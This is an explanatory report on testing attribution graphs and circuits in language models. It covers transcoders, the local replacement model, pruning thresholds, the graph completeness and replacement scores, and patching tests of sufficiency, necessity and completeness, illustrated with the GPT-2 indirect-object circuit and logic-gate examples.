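# Testing attribution graphs for sufficiency, necessity and completeness

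## What are circuits and attribution graphs, and how is a graph pruned?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this work studies large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Researchers often look for circuits, which are small parts of a model that they claim produce a particular behaviour, such as completing an acronym or adding two numbers. The older way to test such a claim is to switch off parts of the model while it runs and measure how the output changes. Since 2025 many researchers have worked with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. They have judged these graphs largely by scores calculated from the graphs themselves, and it is not at all clear that these scores agree with the results of the older tests.

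### Transformers, circuits and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each attention head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and uses it to copy linearly transformed information between positions. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

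Heads and MLPs pass information on through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors kept for each token position. Each component takes the current sum as input, after a normalisation step divides it by a measure of its size, and adds its own output to the stream. Each component's output therefore stays available to all later ones, so we can draw the model as a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. At the end, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

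Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 means the model gives the correct token about 20 times the probability of the wrong one. On the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the correct token is "Austin", and "Sacramento" would be a reasonable wrong token.

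A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which the AI company Anthropic set out its method for building attribution graphs, describes how the term has broadened. In the original definition, the nodes were directions in a network's activation space and the edges were the weights between them. Later authors have applied the term to almost any subgraph of components whose edges come from an attribution or an intervention.

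Ablating a component means replacing the value it computes during a run with another value and letting the rest of the model continue. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's value on a different prompt. This last method is usually called activation patching. If the logit difference drops sharply, the component was contributing to the behaviour. Testing every component this way takes a separate run for each one, which is one reason researchers turned to methods that estimate the effects from gradients.

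### Features and transcoders

Attention heads and MLPs are large, and each does many unrelated jobs. A neuron, which is a single number inside an MLP, is a smaller unit, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

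Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper that presents an open-source library for building attribution graphs, describe the standard way around this, sparse dictionary learning. A second and much wider network takes the activations h from one place in the model and tries to reproduce the activations h′ at some target place. It computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

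where the W's are matrices and the b's are vectors that the network learns in training, and f is a function that allows no negative values. Each entry of z is a feature. Training pushes most entries of z to zero on any given token while keeping the reconstruction close, and z is often 32 or more times as long as h. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and at the output tokens that it makes more or less likely. In many cases a person can then put a name to it: a feature for the word "digital", say, or one that promotes the output "DAG".

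A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input, so it decomposes the model's activations at one point in the computation. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Because the transcoder replaces a step of the computation, a researcher can trace the links from one feature to the next without going through the MLP's own nonlinearity.

A per-layer transcoder reconstructs one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes, with separate decoder weights for each destination, to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over all the features so far:

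ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the feature activations at layer k. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders to minimise the squared reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. Their activation function, JumpReLU, outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values as they are.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in an attribution graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed all the steps into features at layer 1. But the resulting causal structure differs from the model's own. In the same example, the per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, and the cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

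Reconstruction is never perfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. On average, 88 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### The local replacement model

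The simplest way to use a trained transcoder is to substitute it for every MLP and run the result, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. This model only roughly matches the original, because small errors at early layers feed into later ones and grow. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones.

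To explain one particular output, researchers build something closer to the original, the local replacement model, which holds for a single prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record the attention patterns, the denominators of the normalisation steps and the output of every MLP.
2. Put the transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values.
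4. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction of it.

On its own prompt, this model matches the original exactly. The embeddings are identical, and the heads of the first layer receive the same vectors and use the same patterns as in the original, so they write the same output. The features therefore receive the same MLP input as the transcoder did when its error was measured in step 4, and their reconstruction plus the error term equals the recorded output by construction. The residual stream entering the second layer is then also the same, and the argument repeats for each layer up to the logits.

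The match holds because the error terms make up whatever the transcoder misses, so a bad transcoder would match as well as a good one, with larger error terms. It holds only while nothing is changed, because the error terms are constants. If one feature's activation is reduced, a later MLP in the original model may respond in a way that the transcoder features do not, and the frozen attention patterns cannot respond at all. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

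Freezing and error correction are worth that drawback because they make the model linear except for each feature's activation function.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph depicts the local replacement model. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features (one node for each feature at each position where it is active), the error terms and the output logits. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, and nobody can say what they represent.

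An edge carries the direct linear effect of one node on another. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge weight is

E(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the linear weight that connects the two in the local replacement model. That weight adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, whether the route runs straight along the residual stream or passes through attention heads on the way. Routes through other features do not count, since those features have edges of their own. In practice a researcher gets all the edges into one target from a single backward pass that starts at the target's input and treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators as constants. One pass per target is enough, so the cost grows with the number of active features in the prompt.

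Because everything between features is linear, the pre-activation of a feature (the value that goes into its activation function) is the sum of its incoming edges:

h(t) = E(s₁→t) + E(s₂→t) + …

plus a constant if the transcoder has a bias term. This is what makes the edges exact on their own prompt. They split each feature's input into parts with nothing left over, and whatever the transcoder failed to capture appears openly as an edge from an error node.

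The paper's main worked example is an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three paths in the graph start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the right initial in the right position, and all three feed the "DAG" logit and features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. Attribution graphs show the information that attention moved from one position to another, but they don't explain why attention moved it.

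### Influence and pruning

A full attribution graph is too large to read. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning makes the graph smaller, and it requires a measure of how much each node affects the output, directly or indirectly. Ameisen and colleagues call their measure influence.

The calculation starts by replacing every edge weight with its absolute value. For each target, one then divides the incoming weights by their total, so that they sum to 1. A feature with incoming edges of +3, +1 and −1 ends up with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Put these shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A are the shares for direct edges, those of A² cover paths of two steps, those of A³ paths of three, and so on, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The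 sum over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series stops by itself, because edges only run forward through the network and no path can be longer than the network is deep. The entry of B for target t and source s is the total strength of all paths from s to t.

A node's influence is its entry in the output logit's row of B. If the graph has several output logits, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. By default, the circuit-tracer library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability. It also accepts other targets, including a logit difference.

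Because influence uses absolute values, an edge that suppresses the correct answer adds as much to it as one that supports the answer. A node can therefore have high influence whether it mainly supports or suppresses the correct answer.

Pruning then takes two steps. The first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined share of the total reaches a threshold, 80% by default. The second renormalises the edges of the remaining graph, recomputes influence, and scores each edge by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it points to (or that node's probability, if it is an output logit). It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they cover 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues report that these defaults cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For long prompts, they sometimes build only part of the graph,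 starting from the output, always expanding the most influential nodes found so far and treating unexplored nodes as errors.

Ameisen and colleagues call the pruning thresholds arbitrary and say that they picked them by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person can read. Others have largely used similar values. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs and the tools to make them, gives 0.8 as the example node threshold in the documentation of its file format. The code example in the circuit-tracer paper uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges, and *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, keeps edges covering 98% of the remaining influence. The node threshold applies to the sum of the influence scores, which is inflated because every node along a path gets credit for that path. A threshold of 80% therefore does not mean that the kept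 nodes explain 80% of the logit.

What the choice does in practice can be seen from a second acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
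| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04. Removing the next 82 nodes lowers it by 0.13, and removing just 28 more lowers it by another 0.12. The default graph is the version with 55 nodes, so its score has already fallen by about 0.17.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so published figures usually show only part of it. To make this displayed subgraph, researchers choose by hand the nodes that matter most to their explanation and group similar ones into supernodes (for example, three features for the word "digital" become one box). Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their displayed subgraphs suffice for the behaviour, because these often leave out uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

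### The two graph scores

The graph completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. It averages the non-error share of each node's normalised incoming weight, weighting each node by its influence on the output. A node that gets 80% of its input from features and tokens contributes 0.8 before weighting, whether or not those sources are well explained further back. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say the score gives "partial credit".

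The graph replacement score is stricter because it follows whole paths. It is the share of the path strength reaching the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and runs through features, with the rest starting at error nodes. This equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the output logit ends at a token, if the walk chooses each incoming edge with probability equal to its normalised weight. The walk ends when it reaches a node without inputs, which must be a token or an error node.

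The graph completeness and graph replacement scores can differ widely when features form a chain. Suppose that a token feeds the first of three features in a chain, the last feature feeds the output, and 20% of the input at every step comes from an error node. The graph completeness score is 0.8. The graph replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, because the walk can end at an error node at any of the four steps. With only one feature in the chain, graph completeness stays at 0.8 and graph replacement rises to 0.64. This is much of the reason why cross-layer transcoders, which have shorter paths, do better on graph replacement. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the two kinds of transcoder had nearly the same graph completeness score (0.80 for cross-layer, 0.78 for per-layer), but their graph replacement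 scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

Pruning has to lower both scores. If one deleted a node and then renormalised, the nodes it fed would appear better explained than before, so Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how to do this for the graph replacement score in a joint report on Neuronpedia by researchers from several organisations. They add a pruned feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values or normalising.

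A displayed subgraph can be scored the same way, with everything outside the selection treated as unexplained. Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their graph had 1,182 features. An automatic method that sorted 458 of them into eight supernodes reached a graph completeness score of 0.83 and a graph replacement score of 0.53. A person's selection for the same prompt, 21 features in five supernodes, reached 0.70 and 0.30. So a small selection can have a fairly high graph completeness score even when most of the path strength into the output starts at unexplained nodes. Both scores are sums over the edges of a graph that describes the local replacement model, and computing them doesn't involve running the model with anything ablated.

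### Three overloaded words

Readers who move between the patching literature and the attribution-graph literature will meet "faithfulness", "completeness" and "replacement" in both, with different meanings.

In patching work, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares the faithfulness of circuits found by different methods, and reports that two circuits can overlap well without being equally faithful. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to describe whether the local replacement model and the original model respond alike to the same perturbation. Here, "faithfulness" on its own has the patching sense. Normalised faithfulness is the circuit's score minus the fully ablated model's score, divided by the full model's score minus the fully ablated model's score.

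"Completeness" has several meanings. In the sense that comes from Wang and colleagues' work on circuits, as described in the LessWrong post *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a complete circuit contains all the nodes that the model uses for the task. Their formal test, which this report calls subset completeness, ablates the same part of the circuit in both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. Some papers also use "completeness" for how much behaviour is left after ablating the circuit itself. This report calls that experiment a removal test, and calls its counterpart, which ablates everything else, a keep-only test. The graph completeness score is a different measure, and this report always uses its full name. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) calls the two graph scores "completeness and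 replacement sufficiency metrics", although in patching work sufficiency is what a keep-only test measures.

"Replacement" may refer to the rough copy of the whole model, the exact copy for one prompt, or the graph score. In the circuit-tracer library, a ReplacementModel is an object that bundles a model with its transcoders. OpenMOSS, another research group, has built models it calls Complete Replacement Models, which replace attention as well as MLPs with interpretable parts, and Neuronpedia can now generate graphs from them. In this report, "local replacement model" always means the error-corrected copy with frozen attention for a single prompt, and "ablation baseline" means the value substituted for an ablated activation.

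## How do patching studies test whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and complete?

Today's ablation tests come largely from one study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to name the indirect object (Mary) and not the subject (John), whose name occurs twice. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher than the wrong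 name's by 3.56 on average.

### A circuit of 26 heads

Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the attention of the name mover heads from "John" to "Mary". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the duplication signal by another route. Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong. They found the seventh class, the backup name mover heads, only after removing the name mover heads.

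To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over a reference set of sentences. These sentences came from the same templates but had three unrelated names, so no name was the obvious answer. Ordinary IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information. They also averaged within each template so the replacement kept the grammatical information for its position.

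These ablations covered only attention heads. The MLPs, normalisation steps and embeddings ran as usual, and the MLPs matter a good deal. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. Any score for the circuit therefore measures the 26 heads together with all the MLPs. Researchers who re-tested the circuit under other ablations got different scores.

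### Faithfulness and the backup heads

Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the circuit C is running and everything else is ablated, and F(M) for the same average in the full model M. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires that

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. This keep-only test gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient.

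A second experiment showed why this was not enough. GPT-2 small has three name mover heads, and to check that they had not missed a fourth, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer into the output. When they traced the output again, they found that other heads, which had hardly affected the answer before, were now writing the name "Mary". They kept the eight strongest and called them backup name mover heads. Four of these behave much like the regular name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mostly to the subject. After the knockout, the negative name movers also opposed the right answer less, and one of them began to support it.

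Nobody has settled why the model has such backups. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favours networks that can work around a missing part. A circuit that includes the name movers but omits the backups can pass the faithfulness test, because the backups do little when the name movers are present. But it would wrongly predict what happens when someone removes the name movers.

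### Subset completeness and minimality

The completeness criterion deals with this by requiring that the circuit and the model stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small,

where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the full model without K. The gap is called the incompleteness score. Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has two identical routes to the answer, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if we take K to be the whole of C₁, the circuit is empty and fails at the task, while the model carries on through C₂.

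Completeness has to hold for every subset K of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues used three methods to look for subsets that fail. They drew subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads (all the name movers, for example), and ran a greedy search that builds K one head at a time. At each step, the search draws ten heads at random from those still in the circuit and adds to K the one whose removal changes the circuit's score the most.

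The greedy search found subsets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, whereas random subsets and whole classes gave only small scores that made the circuit look complete. One of the high-scoring subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because it mixes several classes, it is hard to say what the circuit lacks. Wang and colleagues left that question open but state that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

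They also scored a naive circuit, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the less clear-cut heads. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's, so the keep-only test gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The two circuits did differ when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads, because the full model without K did far better than the naive circuit without K. When K was found by greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. What we learn from the completeness test thus depends on how K is searched for. The weaker searches showed that the 26 heads were an improvement on the naive circuit, and the greedy search showed that both circuits were incomplete.

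The third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. Without it, one could pass the other two by calling the entire model a circuit. For every head v in C there must be some subset K of the other heads for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A head can pass even if removing it from the intact circuit has little effect, as long as removing it matters once certain other heads are gone. The backup heads pass only because of this rule. For S-inhibition head 8.10 (head 10 in layer 8), the other three S-inhibition heads are removed first, and removing 8.10 as well takes the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For the weakest backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, Wang and colleagues had to remove all the name movers and negative heads first, and the last step moved the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. All 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which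 is a low bar. Because the test uses the absolute size of the change, a head can also pass when removing it has the opposite of the expected effect. With the other two name movers already gone, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Normalised faithfulness and the removal test

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a share of the raw logit difference. But a model with all its components ablated may still prefer the right answer to some extent, and a circuit deserves no credit for that part. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract it. They built circuits out of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents"). Let m(C) be the average score on the task with every node outside C set to its mean. Then

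normalised faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, that is, the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit 1 and the candidate circuit 2.5, the raw share is 83% and the normalised share is 75%. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Nothing keeps the score between those limits. A circuit that leaves out the components opposing the right answer can easily score above 1.

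For completeness, Marks and colleagues apply the same formula to the complement, meaning everything in the model except the circuit:

complement score = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The ideal value here is 0, because a model without the right circuit should be unable to do the task. This report calls this a removal test, and it provides evidence that the circuit is necessary.

The removal test checks the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues for only one subset out of millions. When the subset K is the whole circuit C, C \ K is empty and their incompleteness score becomes |m(∅) − m(M \ C)|. Apart from its sign, this is the numerator of the complement score, which the removal test divides by a constant.

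A circuit can pass for that one subset and fail for others. Suppose that a component A feeds two others, B₁ and B₂, and that the model gives the right answer (score 1) if either of them is working, and otherwise scores 0. A researcher proposes the circuit {A, B₁}:

- In the keep-only test, A feeds B₁ and the score is 1, which is perfect.
- In the removal test, B₂ is still there but has lost its input from A. The score is 0, which is also perfect.
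- For subset completeness, take K = {B₁}. The circuit is left with A alone and scores 0, while the model still has A and B₂ and scores 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the worst possible.

Neither of the simpler tests reveals that the circuit leaves out half of the final step. Many papers still use the removal test because it needs one ablation and no search, and a search over subsets can miss a gap if it doesn't try the subsets that would expose it.

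Removing a circuit can also break the target behaviour because the circuit includes components that support almost everything the model does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use a score called "kill", which equals 1 minus the complement score, with values from a contrast prompt in place of means. They then apply the same removal to other tasks, such as two-digit addition or keeping track of objects, and subtract the average damage there to get a second score, "net". A circuit therefore has a low net score if removing it breaks the other tasks too. This seems a sensible control, though the result will depend on the choice of other tasks.

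### Noising and denoising

Patching with a contrast prompt can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In noising, the model runs on the original (clean) prompt, and the researcher overwrites some activations with their values from the contrast (corrupted) prompt. If the behaviour breaks, those activations were necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the model runs on the contrast prompt, and the researcher puts back some of the clean activations. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. The keep-only and removal tests described above are both noising, since the model runs on the original prompt while the researcher ablates activations outside the circuit (keep-only) or inside it (removal).

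Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising and denoising as symmetric. In their made-up example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone fully restores the behaviour, because the neuron's clean value was computed from a clean head and clean embeddings. Denoising can therefore identify a cross-section of the circuit without revealing the rest. By the same logic, restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer would recover any behaviour but wouldn't show how the model produces it.

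Patching in either direction can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but miss those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

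The two patching directions miss different things, which is easiest to see by treating parts of a circuit as logic gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately and the contributions add up.

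They built the gates into a toy model with two attention heads, A₁ and A₂. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, and x is the sum of the two outputs. The OR gate outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is 1 when both heads are active (x = 2) or only one is (x = 1), and 0 when both are ablated (x = 0).

Noising tests head A₁ by starting with both heads active and ablating A₁. The output stays at 1, so the measured effect is 0. The same happens with A₂, so a researcher who patches one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output completely. Denoising starts with both heads ablated and restores A₁. The output goes from 0 to 1, and the same holds for A₂, so denoising finds both heads.

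For the AND gate, the output is ReLU(x − 1), and the results reverse. For the ADDER gate, Chen and colleagues raise the second head's output to 1.5, so the total is 2.5. The table gives the effect of patching A₁ in each direction. The last two columns give the scores for a circuit that contains A₁ and wrongly omits A₂.

| Gate | Noising A₁ | Denoising A₁ | Normalised faithfulness of {A₁} | Complement score of {A₁} |
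|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | −1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A circuit that includes only one branch of an OR gate has perfect faithfulness, and only its complement score, which should be 0, shows that something is missing. A circuit that includes only one branch of an AND gate has a perfect complement score but no faithfulness. The smallest circuit that passes the keep-only test will therefore tend to include only one branch of each OR gate, and the smallest circuit that passes the removal test will tend to include only one branch of each AND gate. To find the whole mechanism, a researcher needs to use both tests and not aim for the smallest circuit.

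Backup heads are OR gates in this sense, but imperfect ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on self-repair in language models, known as the Hydra effect, in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. Noising will therefore usually detect the main component but underestimate its effect. In GPT-2 small, this can change how components rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers as a group and measured an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. They then repeated the measurement many times while holding various later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate. The average effect was then 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

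### What happens when one combines the two directions

Researchers now rarely search for circuits by hand, and most automatic methods rely on noising. Chen and colleagues group these methods into three families, each of which fails on the OR gate in a different way. A greedy method such as ACDC tests the model's edges one by one and permanently deletes any edge whose corruption barely changes the output. It deletes whichever branch of the OR gate it tests first, then keeps the other because that branch has become essential. A mask-learning method such as Edge Pruning optimises all edges together for faithfulness and small size. It also keeps one branch, but which one depends on its random starting point.

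Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by a gradient. In the toy OR gate with both heads active, the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP misses both branches. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. If both heads rise together from 0 to 1 between those inputs, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and each head gets a score of 0.5. Averaging finds both heads in this simple case, but the scores don't show that the heads are substitutes for each other.

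As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose running each method with both noising and denoising and combining the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. They tried this with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, for three tasks: IOI, choosing a plausible later year ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15…"), and matching "themselves" or "herself" to a subject. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

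Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, as expected if noising-only circuits leave out backup routes. The gap was widest for EAP, as expected from the toy model. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits per setting with different seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of noising-only circuits differed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits, by an average of about 90 edges with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP.

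In the keep-only test the two kinds of circuit were about equal, and denoising-only circuits were worse. EAP was again the exception, with combined circuits clearly better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to claim their circuits are better than existing ones without a difference in faithfulness. I would add that their caution follows from the theory, because a circuit with one branch of every OR gate is already as faithful as it can get.

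Sorting edges into gates relies on two assumptions. The first is that the noising and denoising circuits are of comparable size, since otherwise ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues give the two circuits equal numbers of edges. The second, which their proofs require, is that the receiving component connects directly to the output, with no gates in between. In their experiments, "completeness" refers to a removal test, not subset completeness.

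The gates recovered for IOI fit the known circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, the induction heads needed both duplicate token and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as the several S-inhibition heads that feed the backup name movers. The S-inhibition heads also feed the name movers themselves, which makes this a real case of the earlier example with A, B₁ and B₂. Removing a circuit that includes the S-inhibition heads could therefore disable the backups too, even if the circuit's author didn't know about them.

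### Scoring a method over many circuit sizes

All these scores belong to a single circuit, but a discovery method usually ranks every edge by importance and leaves the cut-off to the researcher. Two methods may then look better or worse depending on where one cuts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, avoid the choice by measuring normalised faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They ablate everything outside the circuit with values from a contrast prompt. If k is the fraction of edges in the circuit Cₖ, their two scores are

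CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

There are two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want the components that help the model do a task, so they count a circuit that outperforms the model as a success. Others want every component that matters, including those that hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues knocked both negative name mover heads out of their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. A method that leaves out such heads will score better on CPR, because its circuit outperforms the model,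 and worse on CMD.

The integrals also give most of their weight to large circuits. Half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only about a hundredth lies below 1%. Yet a circuit with half of a model's edges explains very little, and nobody could read it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise this objection and propose a score that measures the area on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. For one task, they compare a ranking that recovers the behaviour early with one that recovers it late and overshoots. The early ranking scores worse on both CPR and CMD but better on their score.

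In the benchmark's first round, the version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs did best overall. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking of edges. Exact patching of every edge was not reliably better than these estimates, scoring 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, another small open model. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that it tests one edge at a time, so it can go wrong where edges interact, as in OR gates.

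*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits on the same benchmark. An ensemble that averages the scores of four methods did best on CPR, scoring 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, up from 1.85 for EAP-IG. On CMD, where lower is better, a team that dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples did especially well. But the margins were thin (0.02 against 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small), and on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the method scored 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

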